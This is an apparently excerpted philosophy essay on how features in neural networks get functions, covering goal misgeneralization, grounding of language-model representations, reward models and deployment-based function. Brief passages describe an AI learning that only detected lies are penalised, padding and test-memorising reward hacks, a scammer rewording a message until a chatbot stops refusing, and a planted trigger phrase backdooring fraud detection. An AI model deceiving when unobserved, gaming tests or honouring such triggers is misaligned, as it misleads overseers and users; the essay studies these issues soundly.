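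Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent may still learn to pursue a proxy, such as reaching the corner, if the proxy rarely conflicts with the true goal in training. If each level is scored from 0 to 1 and conflicts are possible in a share α of training levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training usually gets only within some margin ε of the best possible average, so if α is no larger than ε, it can end with an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if conflicts occur in 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels, and each can cost the agent more than half a point, then some agent loses at most 0.01 points on average in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

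The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, not that training will produce it, so it is consistent with the success of randomising 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that repeatedly choose the levels where the current agent's score is furthest below the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the cheese, these methods give it more levels with the cheese away from the corner. They reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

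Even when the properties sometimes occurred apart in training, the training record can show only which one earned the reward. Researchers have to test separately whether training made the feature track that property.

The exceptions may also favour a property that the developers didn't want. The online essay *Reward Function Design* observes that penalising an AI system for lying looks the same as penalising it for getting caught lying. If the trainers miss some lies, those lies are the exceptions, and the system learns from them that only detected lies are penalised. A feature that training strengthened because it predicted detection would have a fairly clear function on the training-history account, but not the one the developers wanted.

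### When they never came apart

In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level, but the game gave the reward for getting the coin, not for reaching the end. So Millikan can still say that the agent's success required the coin.

Suppose the programmers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the coin's usual position. On the training levels, it would have received the same rewards at the same moments. With the same random numbers, gradient descent would have made the same updates and produced identical weights. On Millikan's account, running past a moved coin would still be a mistake for the agent rewarded for reaching the coin, and correct for the agent rewarded for reaching the position. A defender of the account can accept this, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. But an auditor couldn't use this difference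 in function to predict any difference in the agents' behavior.

Sometimes both properties are part of what earns the reward, so the cause of the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems.

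Their formal definition still needs such a standard. It tests whether an agent's path looks goal-directed by comparing how well the path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a policy that pursues none. A path that looks goal-directed but earns low reward counts as misgeneralization. In a simple grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed, whether the path led to the right place or the wrong one. Only the reward separates the two cases, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition has no formal criterion for low reward.

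### What learning bias can explain

The agent's preference for yellow must come from something other than the reward. An inductive bias is a tendency of a network's design and training method to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy uses simpler properties or brings more frequent signs of progress. In one of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

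Arguably, bias helps determine a feature's function. Once the maze agent responded to yellow, that response led it to the reward. If it didn't respond to the line's shape, a response to shape can't explain any of its success. Neander makes the same argument about frogs and nutrition. Bias would then determine which sensitivity training could strengthen.

However, the bias didn't make yellow more useful than shape, since an agent that responded to shape would have earned just as much reward in training. In biology, if one of two equally beneficial mutations arises more often, that can explain why most animals have the resulting trait, but the trait gets its function from its benefits. Similarly, a learning bias can explain which feature a network has, but on the training-history account, the feature has a function only if it helped during training.

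This limits what the account implies about new inputs. The maze agent never saw a gem in training, so it was never rewarded for responding to one. If a single mechanism detects yellow in both the lines and the gem, the agent's response to the gem comes from a sensitivity that training strengthened, and on Neander's account it is correct. If the gem attracts the agent through some other mechanism, such as a reaction to its outline, the response is a by-product with no function, like an adversarial bug. Researchers could test which mechanism is responsible by finding the feature that guides the agent to yellow lines, removing it, and checking whether the agent still prefers the gem.

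## Choosing between text, human judgement and the world

Some candidates for a feature's function can be further removed from the network than others. Suppose a language model has a feature that activates when a text describes rain. Its function might be to track the contexts in which people use the word "rain", what people believe about the rain, or the rain itself. If the model reads a mistaken report of rain that everybody believes, the activation is an error only if the feature's function is to track rain. If the model reads about a rainstorm in a novel, which nobody believes is real, the activation is an error if the function is to track rain or people's beliefs, but not if it is to track how people use the word.

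### Two conditions for reaching the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a network trained only on text can have internal states about things outside text, however people interpret its output. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), answers that it can if the states meet two conditions:

- They stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world.
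- A history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text had encountered rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with enriched uranium, which most of us have never been near but can think about because other people told us about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. This weakens the correlation between the word "rain" and rain but need not remove it.

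The second condition is harder to meet because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and a prediction can be right even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. They argue that the model can also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it fulfils by predicting tokens.

Their main argument for this concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further, often on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and mark the more truthful one, x⁺, over the other, x⁻. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on these pairs without a separate reward model, by minimising

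L = −log σ(β[ln(π(x⁺)/π₀(x⁺)) − ln(π(x⁻)/π₀(x⁻))]),

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before fine-tuning and β is a constant. Each update makes the more truthful answer more likely relative to the other. If an internal state persists because the information it carried made truthful answers more likely, then Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that carrying this information is its function. The model doesn't have to be very accurate. Even one that often invents facts can have a feature for tracking rain, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping.

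The formula has no term for the weather, so rain affects an update only if it affects which answer the judges mark as x⁺. Most of the dispute about fine-tuning is over whether this indirect influence is enough.

Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how well it performs. This seems right about whole models, but the objection still matters for individual features. A rain feature may have formed during pre-training, and comparing answers about medieval history may have done nothing to preserve it. The fine-tuning formula also discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, so a feature can survive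 because fine-tuning didn't change it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit, claiming functions of this kind only for subjects in which the judges emphasised accuracy.

One could also say that the word "rain" in a model's output refers to rain because people have long used it that way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds this appeal to history powerful but warns that it risks making reference look too thin. Even if it explains what the word refers to, it wouldn't tell us what the feature behind the word is for.

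### What predicting text selects for

The case for stopping at text is clearest in Word2Vec, a simpler system that Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. The algorithm learns a vector for each word, called its embedding. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract from Umeå University, describes a project to apply teleosemantics to language models, beginning with Word2Vec. On Mallory's analysis, an embedding's descriptive content (what it represents as being the case) concerns the contexts in which the word occurs.

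The way the algorithm learns makes this plausible. In a common version, it receives pairs of words that occurred near each other in a text, mixed with k times as many random pairs, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(v · u), where v is the vector for the first word and u is a separate vector for its neighbour. With enough dimensions, the loss is lowest when

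v · u = ln[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − ln k,

where P(w, c) is how often words w and c occur together and P(w)P(c) is how often they would do so by chance. If "umbrella" occurs near "rain" 20 times as often as chance would predict, and k is 5, then v · u is ln 4, or about 1.4. Only counts of words enter the calculation, so if a wet country and a dry one produced the same texts, the algorithm would learn the same vectors from both.

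*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) draws a similar conclusion about large language models. It argues that they have trouble meeting the requirement about selection history, and that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. It adds that a system can have some abilities that concern the world, including understanding, without representing the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends the restriction to fine-tuned models, arguing that they too learn to predict tokens throughout training and that any implicit beliefs they may have concern correlations between tokens.

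Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes select for states about the world. Many sentences can express the same fact, so a network can predict them more efficiently by storing the fact once. For example, with 190 countries and 50 ways to ask for a capital, a network could memorise 9,500 separate answers or learn 190 capitals and 50 forms of question.

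But the saving doesn't show that the stored state is for tracking capitals. If most writers wrongly believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, the network would predict their sentences most efficiently by storing "Sydney". Storing what writers believe wouldn't always work best either. Writers often use the phrase "black sheep", although they know that most sheep are white.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, the network whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited its board signal. They argue that training on lists of moves gave the signal the function of tracking the board. They limit the claim to a few such domains, because games have fixed pieces and explicit rules that ordinary conversation lacks.

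Othello is also unusual because the list of moves determines where every disc is, whereas a weather report doesn't determine the weather. A signal that tracks the board resulting from the moves is therefore right and wrong in exactly the same cases as one that tracks the corresponding pattern in the list, just as a detector for three-sided shapes would agree with one for three-angled shapes. To separate text from world in Othello, we would need something like a clerk miscopying a move from a real game, so that the transcript no longer matched the physical board. Training on that transcript would reward the network for following the error.

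### When a network's structure matches the world's

Researchers sometimes infer that a network represents the world because relations among its internal states match relations among things outside it. A language model's activations for colour words, for instance, may lie close together when the colours look similar. Williams calls this a structural correspondence and argues that it is not enough to establish representation, because such matches are easy to find. For example, distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy.

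In Williams's view, a correspondence can give states their content only if the system exploits it. Later processing has to respond to the internal relations, and the system's success at its task has to depend on how well those relations match the external ones. He cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as some evidence that models can meet the first requirement. They found that a language model adds a particular vector in certain layers to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, "China" became "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

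To decide whether the match contributes to success, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but the news hasn't spread, so most people still write "Warsaw". A model that also answers "Warsaw" is right if its task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. He argues that training history determines the task. Pre-training rewarded likely words, whereas fine-tuning on judgements of honesty rewarded answers partly because they were true. We therefore can't use structural correspondence to show that features represent the world without also asking how the model was trained.

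Williams allows that a network could track the world as a means of predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might work out a country's real capital and then output a plausible wrong answer. The output's function would be to predict words, but an internal feature could still have the function of tracking capitals.

He also proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would adjust the activations to match either the real pairings of countries and capitals or the pairings that are most common in text, and compare the effects on performance. Australia and Nigeria would be useful cases, because people probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Researchers would measure how well a pre-trained model predicts text, or how often a model fine-tuned for accuracy gives true answers.

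Williams notes that an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) comes close. They moved two models' activations towards or away from the values that matched a city's real coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But the models had no fine-tuning on human feedback, so Williams thinks their success should depend on the probability of an answer rather than its truth. The experiment also didn't test the rival correspondence between activations and patterns in text.

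### Borrowing a connection from human judges

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning shifts what a model represents toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also denies that fine-tuning connects a model directly to the world. A judge compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a signal that makes similar text more or less likely. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, but a language model's mistake affects its training only if a judge notices it. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from that of the judges. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly points out that people can easily distort whatever truths reach a model through them.

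Training that relies on human judgement can still produce functions that concern the world. Suppose a trainer hides explosives in some suitcases and rewards a dog for sitting beside them. The reward depends on what the trainer believes, but it is natural to say that the dog's response has the function of indicating explosives. The dog can smell the explosives itself, whereas a language model has no comparable access to what its text describes. But the uranium example shows that indirect information needn't prevent a function from concerning the world either. Cojocariu's charge is strongest when the model learns about rain only from what people write and its errors count only if people notice them. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on other people's reports makes language models substantially different from animals.

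Cojocariu illustrates the charge with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. "Outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its associations will change only when the settlers' writing enters its training data. The case is less damaging than it seems, because Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the model's states have the function of tracking the world and that this advice is a mistake. A frog moved to a place full of lead pellets would also keep snapping at them. Cojocariu could answer that the frog's signal at least stops when the pellet disappears. But some of the model's features would also respond to present conditions on Mars if a settler typed that a dust storm had started.

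The weather makes no further difference to the update once we know what the judges believed, but this doesn't establish that the feature's function is to track human beliefs. By the same reasoning, a frog's signal would be for tracking absorbed nourishment, since once we know how much nourishment the frog absorbed, it makes no further difference to the frog's survival whether the food was a fly. Few people would accept that conclusion. Comparing cases in which the judges were right with cases in which they were wrong is more informative.

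### Quality or approval in a reward model

A reward model's features raise the same question of whether training on raters' choices gave them the function of tracking quality or of tracking the raters' approval. The final score's function is better described as tracking approval, since the loss compares the score only with the raters' choices. Williams accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy for human reviewers. But a feature can help predict approval by tracking something else, such as an aspect of quality. If raters check the arithmetic in an answer, for example, a feature that responds to arithmetic errors will help predict their choices.

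Whether training favours a feature that tracks truth depends largely on the kind of mistakes the raters made. Suppose that each training pair contains a true answer and a false one, and that raters choose the true answer 90% of the time. If the other 10% are random slips, nothing in the answers predicts them, so no feature can achieve a lower loss than one that tracks truth. Training adjusts that feature's weight until the model gives the true answer a 90% chance of being preferred.

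Now suppose the errors come from misconceptions the raters share, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A feature that tracks popular opinion could predict every choice. The weight on opinion keeps growing, as the weight on accuracy did in the accuracy-and-length example, while the weight on truth levels off, as the weight on length did. From the first update, the model prefers the popular falsehood whenever opinion and truth conflict. Training also strengthens the truth feature, but only because popular opinion was usually right.

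One reward model can contain both a feature for tracking an aspect of quality, such as truth, and a feature for tracking what raters believe. Someone could argue that even the truth feature is for predicting approval, since tracking truth helped only by improving that prediction. But both steps contributed, as in the example of the antelope's haemoglobin. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about making content fully determinate in a scientific theory. An engineer still has to know whether the raters' errors were random or shared, because more labels from the same raters would average out random errors but strengthen a feature that tracks a shared misconception.

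The raters' own beliefs may also differ from the standard that the developers asked them to apply. If a company tells raters to reject all medical advice, a rater may reject an answer that she believes is true and useful. A feature strengthened by training on such judgements tracks neither quality as she sees it nor her approval. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a network's contents may be partly or wholly "alien" if training selects for tracking properties that match no human concept.

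When a chatbot learns from a reward model, the reward model's score determines each update, whether or not a person ever reads the answer. If the reward model favours padding that raters would have rejected, training makes the chatbot pad its answers more, even though this neither improves the answers nor wins the raters' approval. The argument from fine-tuning therefore applies more directly to direct preference optimisation, where every update uses a judge's actual choice.

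### Feedback that separates the candidates

Developers can remove raters' approval from the training signal by basing the reward on something else. This is easiest in programming, because a computer can run the answers. Consider three invented programs that are supposed to sort any list of numbers:

| Program | Raters who only read the code | Twenty fixed tests | New lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
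| Correct but untidy | reject | pass | works |
| Tidy, but drops repeated numbers | approve | fail | often fails |
| Stores the answers to the twenty tests | reject | pass | fails |

In a comparison of the first two programs, training on the raters' choices would strengthen a feature that tracks tidiness, and training on the test results would weaken it. If only test results determine the reward, a feature can't have been selected for tracking approval. But the third program passes without being correct, so the feature might be for predicting success on the tests rather than correctness. Developers can make passing a better indicator of correctness by running new random tests each time. A program that fails on 1% of lists has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests (0.99¹⁰⁰), but only a 0.7% chance of passing 500. People still decide what the tests check, so a mistake in the specification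 would affect every test.

Measured outcomes raise a similar problem. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. The newspaper mentions rain on 10% of days, because drizzle isn't news. Residents notice it on 25%, because they sleep through some of it, and a rain gauge records it on 31%, because a sprinkler sometimes wets the gauge. A forecaster who must give the same probability every day minimises the average loss

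−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

by setting the forecast p equal to q, the frequency of whatever event the scoring uses. The best forecast is therefore 10%, 25% or 31%, depending on the source of the feedback, and none of these is the true frequency of rain. Replacing residents with a gauge removes human belief from the feedback but introduces the gauge's own errors.

Robot training can come closer to using feedback from the world, depending on the method. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that take in images, language and the robot's bodily state and produce actions. They suggest that training selects some of these models' internal states for helping to bring about particular results in the world. Their suggestion is most convincing when the training signal measures the result, such as whether a cup ended up on the table. If training instead compares the robot's movements with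 recorded demonstrations, it rewards the robot for copying the demonstrator, much as pre-training rewards a language model for writing what people wrote.

Combining several kinds of feedback would give better evidence than any one of them alone. Newspapers don't report drizzle, residents miss rain at night and the gauge reacts to sprinklers. If a network learned from all three and the same feature reduced the error on each, rain would be the best explanation for the feature's success, because it affects all three sources and their errors have different causes. For a reward model, developers could combine raters' choices, executed tests and measured results, provided that the same misconception had not influenced all of them.

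## Assigning function by the conditions of deployment

People often use a model for a task that its training didn't reward. For example, a company may train a language model only to predict the next token and then use it to answer customers' questions about capital cities. On the training-history account, the model's features keep the functions they got from predicting text. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that the features instead get their functions from the company's purpose.

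The programme of the 2026 annual conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) lists this talk under Iwan Williams's name. As of June 2026, his profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, listed nine publications but no full version of the talk. The talk's view differs from that of his paper on structural correspondence, where he let training history determine what counts as success for a model. In the abstract of a 2025 Umeå University seminar talk, *Innehållsbestämning för AI-representationer*, he tentatively suggested that we usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails "on our terms, relative to its deployment context". He also takes part in a Danish research programme, the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, which lists the role of users' and designers' intentions among its research questions.

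### From the purpose of a system to the function of a feature

On this account, an AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A component of the system has the function of doing F if its doing F helps the system do G. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, whatever task it was trained on. A feature that helps by carrying information about capital cities has the function of carrying that information, and so it represents capital cities.

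In the example where Poland has moved its capital but the news hasn't spread, a pre-trained model's answer "Warsaw" is a success on the training-history account. On the deployment account, the answer is a mistake if people use the model to look up capitals, but correct if a linguist uses it to study what people write.

Williams sets three requirements for an account of function in AI systems:

- Normativity: a component can fail to do what it is supposed to do.
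- Misrepresentation: a component can be wrong about what it represents.
- Explanatory relevance: the functions help to explain what interpretability researchers want to explain.

Deployment functions, unlike role functions, meet the normativity requirement, because the standard for a component comes from what the whole system is supposed to do. The chatbot is supposed to answer correctly, so a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution to correct answers. If that contribution was to carry information about capitals, the failure is also a misrepresentation.

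The definition's verdicts depend heavily on what counts as "characteristic". Suppose developers compress the model to fit on a phone and disable the capitals feature in the process. The feature contributes nothing in the phone version, so under the definition it has no function there and can't malfunction. A defender of the definition could compare it with the feature in the original model, which still contributes. But the two count as versions of one feature because developers made one from the other, so the account would then rely partly on history.

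Williams accepts that training history can also supply norms and determine what counts as an error, so his case depends mainly on explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers look inside models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. He argues that they therefore want to explain how the model performs on the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from what training stabilised.

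Biologists have a similar disagreement. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, review an objection to the view that past selection gives an organ its function. William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, and if that view is right, he was lucky that the heart's present effect matched the selected one. A researcher who studies only a finished network is in Harvey's position. The objection isn't conclusive, because people can identify something without knowing what makes it what it is, as they did with water long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

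Training history also helps researchers predict failures. If people use the CoinRun agent to collect coins, running past a coin is a failure, and we can predict it because we know the coin was always at the end of the level in training. A defender of deployment functions can accept this and say that training explains why the network computes what it does, while the purpose people use it for determines which results count as errors.

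### Functions that nobody knew about

Engineers know what a thermostat's metal strip does, but they train networks without having beliefs about what the features inside them do. According to Williams, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks therefore have no functions derived from people's intentions.

Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, but they could not have conceived of these structures. He argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. On this view, people's intentions only have to determine the purpose of the whole, and each part's function depends on how it contributes to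 that purpose, even if nobody knows how it does so.

The reply answers Hurshman if we agree that the minerals had a function, but it doesn't show that the function came from intentions alone. If Roman builders kept using the mixture because their harbours lasted, then the minerals' effect also explains why later batches contained them, which makes that effect a candidate for a selected-effect function. To separate the two accounts, we would have to consider the first batch anyone poured, because its minerals had a deployment function immediately but no earlier successes to give them a selected-effect function.

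The reply also makes functions very common, because any feature that improves performance by any amount has one, even if nobody knows about the improvement. In a reward model with thousands of features, many will help slightly by accident, and researchers will struggle to tell which. For example, if removing a feature changes the model's choice in 5% of comparisons, researchers need about 200,000 comparisons for a gain of 0.1 percentage points to be twice the standard error. A defender of the reply could require a minimum contribution, but would then have to say how large it should be.

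### What a feature would do

Some philosophers who reject historical accounts of function appeal to what a trait would do rather than to what anyone wants from it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon cite Arno Wouters's observation that functional explanations in biology usually concern what a trait would produce in some context and what would be missing without it.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it gives a creature a propensity that makes it more likely to survive in its natural habitat. A useful mutation can therefore have a function in the first animal that carries it, before it has ever helped that animal. Likewise, a feature could have a function before anyone used the model. But a model has no obvious natural habitat. If we choose the training distribution, a feature's function again depends on history, and if we choose the conditions that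 developers had in mind, it again depends on their intentions.

According to Bence Nanay's modal theory (2010), a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness in possible situations close to the actual one. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because the animal would be more likely to survive if the heart pumped. This explains malfunction without appealing to ancestors. The reward model would choose answers better if the feature rose only for thorough ones, so on this theory the feature has the function of tracking thoroughness, and its response to the padded answer is a mistake.

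The model might also choose better if a feature for French punctuation rose only for thorough answers, but nobody would call that feature a broken thoroughness detector. Nanay considers only nearby possibilities in order to exclude such cases. In a network, we could measure nearness by how far the weights must move before the feature tracks thoroughness. A length feature would probably need a smaller change than a punctuation feature, but researchers would still have to choose a measure of distance and a cut-off.

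Other theories base function on a goal found in the system's own behaviour. Christopher Boorse defined a trait's function as its contribution to the goals of a system that adjusts its behaviour to reach the same result in varying conditions. The CoinRun agent steers around obstacles and keeps heading right, so its features might serve the goal of moving right, in which case they work correctly even when the agent runs past a coin. On the deployment account, the features fail in the same run if people use the agent to collect coins. A reward model computes a score for each answer without adjusting anything to reach a result, so it seems to have no goals of its own.

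The online essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* bases a standard of correctness on the mechanisms by which an artefact compensates for disturbances. These mechanisms keep the artefact directed at the same thing, which determines what counts as the artefact being broken or fooled, even without an explicit intention. For example, subtracting the heat of a thermometer's own battery makes sense if the thermometer is supposed to measure the air and not its own casing. Similarly, if a later layer of the reward model lowered the length signal whenever an answer repeated itself, this would be some evidence that the model was tracking thoroughness. But we could also describe that layer as computing a second property, non-repetitive length, so calling it a correction already assumes a target.

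García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose a stricter theory, in which functions depend on the work organisms do to counter their own tendency towards disorder. A reward model doesn't maintain itself, so its features would have no functions in this sense.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the function of a representation depends partly on its causal origin and partly on the later subsystems that use it. These subsystems are part of the network, so their use of the representation can stay the same when people change how they use the network's output. For example, if a team starts picking the answer that a reward model scores lowest instead of highest, the model's final layer still uses the length feature in the same way.

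### Measuring a feature's contribution

To apply the deployment account, we need to know whether a feature helps the system to fulfil its purpose. Let Q be the deployment distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs in use. Let m be a measure of how well an output serves the purpose. The feature's contribution is then

C(Q, m) = Eₓ∼Q [m(M(x)) − m(M′(x))],

where M(x) and M′(x) are again the outputs before and after ablation. Unlike the average effect on the score, C shows whether the feature makes the system better or worse at its task.

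Suppose a company uses the reward model to choose the better of two answers. In some pairs, the longer answer is better because it explains more. In the others, the longer answer is padded and the shorter one is better. With the length feature the model chooses correctly at the rates in the first column, and without it at the rates in the second:

| Kind of pair | Correct with the feature | Correct without it | Difference |
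| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer explains more | 95% | 80% | +15 points |
| Longer answer is padded | 50% | 80% | −30 points |

If a share p of the pairs contains a padded answer, the contribution is

C = 0.15(1 − p) − 0.30p = 0.15 − 0.45p.

This is positive only if p is below one third. The feature therefore helps a company that sees padding in 10% of pairs and harms one that sees it in half of them.

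The sign also depends on m. A company might count every mistake equally, or it might count choosing a padded answer as four mistakes if its customers particularly dislike padding. Or it might promise a minimum standard and look only at the kind of pair on which the model does worst. The table gives the feature's contribution in points per 100 comparisons.

| Share of padded pairs | All mistakes equal | Choosing padding counts four times | Worst kind of pair only |
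| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +10.5 | +1.5 | −30 |
| 20% | +6 | −12 | −30 |
| 50% | −7.5 | −52.5 | −30 |

In every cell, the network is the same and the company wants helpful answers, so a purpose as general as "choose helpful answers" doesn't determine whether the feature has a function.

The formula also doesn't identify F. It measures how much the feature helps, but the definition requires us to say how it helps. In the 10% case, as in the opening case, the feature could help by tracking length or by tracking fuller explanations. Experiments would support both descriptions, since the feature rises when we add padding to an answer, but stops helping when we break the link between length and explanation. The frog example raises the same problem, but for past usefulness instead of present usefulness. The purpose of the system favours the fuller explanation, much as Millikan's account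 favours food, but only if we have a reason to describe the feature by what the system needs and not by what the feature responds to.

### Choosing the deployment distribution

A company could estimate Q from logs of past conversations. The feature's function would then depend on history after all, though on the history of use rather than training. The company could instead forecast next year's conversations, but then a wrong forecast would assign the feature a function it turns out not to have. Or the company could use the conversations it designed the service for, even if customers ask about other things.

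Defining a function by future use raises an old worry. García-Valdecasas and Deacon explain that if we define a trait's function by a result that doesn't exist yet, it is unclear how that result could help explain why the trait exists. The deployment account largely avoids this problem because the company's purpose exists before the results do, and because the account doesn't use the function to explain how the feature arose.

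A model can also change its own deployment distribution. Suppose the company uses the reward model to train a chatbot, and later has the same reward model choose between the chatbot's answers. At first, 10% of pairs contain padding. The chatbot learns to pad its answers because length raises the score, and the share rises to 50%. The length feature's contribution falls from +10.5 points to −7.5, although the reward model and the company's purpose haven't changed. The feature has lost its function because the chatbot learned to exploit it if Q means current inputs, but if Q means the inputs the company designed the system for, the feature keeps its function and now works in conditions that don't suit it.

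Someone who has seen the results could choose whichever Q gives the verdict they prefer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem about the principles that connect a model's internal states to the things they are about. It counts these principles as part of the system only if they are fixed at deployment, not chosen afterwards to rationalise success. An auditor could likewise write down Q and m before running any ablations. This would prevent the auditor from fitting the distribution to the result, but two careful auditors could still write down different distributions.

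The training-history account leaves less to choose, because the examples, their frequencies and the loss are on record. The developers have already chosen the distribution and measure, but they may have chosen badly. If help-desk customers differ from the raters who labelled the training pairs, a precise answer about those pairs may be of little use to the company.

### Hard cases for deployment functions

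Two deployers can have opposed purposes without giving a feature opposed functions. Suppose a news site uses a headline-scoring model to remove exaggerated headlines, and an advertiser uses the same model to find the most exaggerated ones. A feature that tracks exaggeration helps both in the same way. Deployers give a feature different functions only when their purposes depend on different properties, as when one team picks helpful answers and another flags overlong replies. This can happen even if a single server handles both teams' requests.

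A defender can reply that a feature's function depends on the system in which it operates. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which consists largely of parameters that developers train and then usually leave fixed, from the larger system in which the model runs, which can include parts outside the model, such as a database. The two teams therefore run different systems that share one model, and the same feature can have a different function in each. This removes the contradiction, but a label attached to the shared model then has to name the system as well. The training-history account assigns the feature the same function for both teams, which is simpler for an engineer who maintains the shared weights but less useful to whichever team that function doesn't suit.

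Misuse is a harder case because the definition includes the purposes of users as well as those of designers and deployers. Suppose a chatbot has a feature that detects fraud and makes it refuse to help. A scammer keeps rewriting a message until the chatbot stops refusing, to find a version that victims will trust. The feature's function for the company is to indicate whether a message is fraudulent, but it helps the scammer by indicating whether a message looks fraudulent. If the feature's activation stays low on a convincing scam, that is an error given the company's purpose but correct given the scammer's.

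The defender can accept both verdicts, since saying that something has a function in this sense doesn't imply moral approval. A crowbar can have the function of breaking into houses when a burglar uses it. The defender could instead give the company's purpose priority over unauthorised uses, but this would require an additional rule, because the definition treats designing, deploying and using alike. On the training-history account, the scammer's purpose is irrelevant. If training rewarded the chatbot for refusing actual fraud, the feature has the function of detecting fraud, whoever types the message. But an attacker can also interfere with training. If someone plants examples that teach the model to approve any message containing a certain phrase, a feature that detects the phrase has a function on the training-history account and works correctly when it lets a scam through. It has no deployment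 function for the company, because it doesn't help with anything the company wants.

A feature may help only in conditions that never occur in deployment. Suppose a help-desk chatbot has a feature that detects reports of a gas leak and makes the chatbot tell the customer to leave the building. If nobody reports a leak, removing the feature does not change performance on the actual inputs, so C is zero.

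A defender of this account can reply that Q should include conditions the company wanted to be prepared for, just as a sprinkler has a function in a building that never burns. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a gas leak, a log of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Yet if the company considers a missed leak as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, a feature that catches every leak is worth as much as one that prevents an ordinary mistake in every 100 conversations. The defender must limit which conditions count, because almost any feature would help in some imaginable situation. The company's safety plan might supply that limit, but if nobody at the company ever thought of gas leaks, the defender must appeal to what the company would have wanted. On the training-history account, the feature has its function if examples of leaks, or of similar emergencies, strengthened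 it during training, regardless of how often leaks come up in deployment.

The most serious problem for the deployment account is a feature that undermines the system's purpose. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications by ability, and an auditor finds a feature that responds to signs that the applicant is a woman and lowers the score. The feature makes the ranking worse, so on this account it doesn't have the function of carrying information about gender. If content depends on deployment functions, it doesn't represent gender either. Yet "the model represents the applicant's gender and marks women down" is the sort of explanation auditors look for, and Williams himself includes predicting failures among the aims his account should serve.

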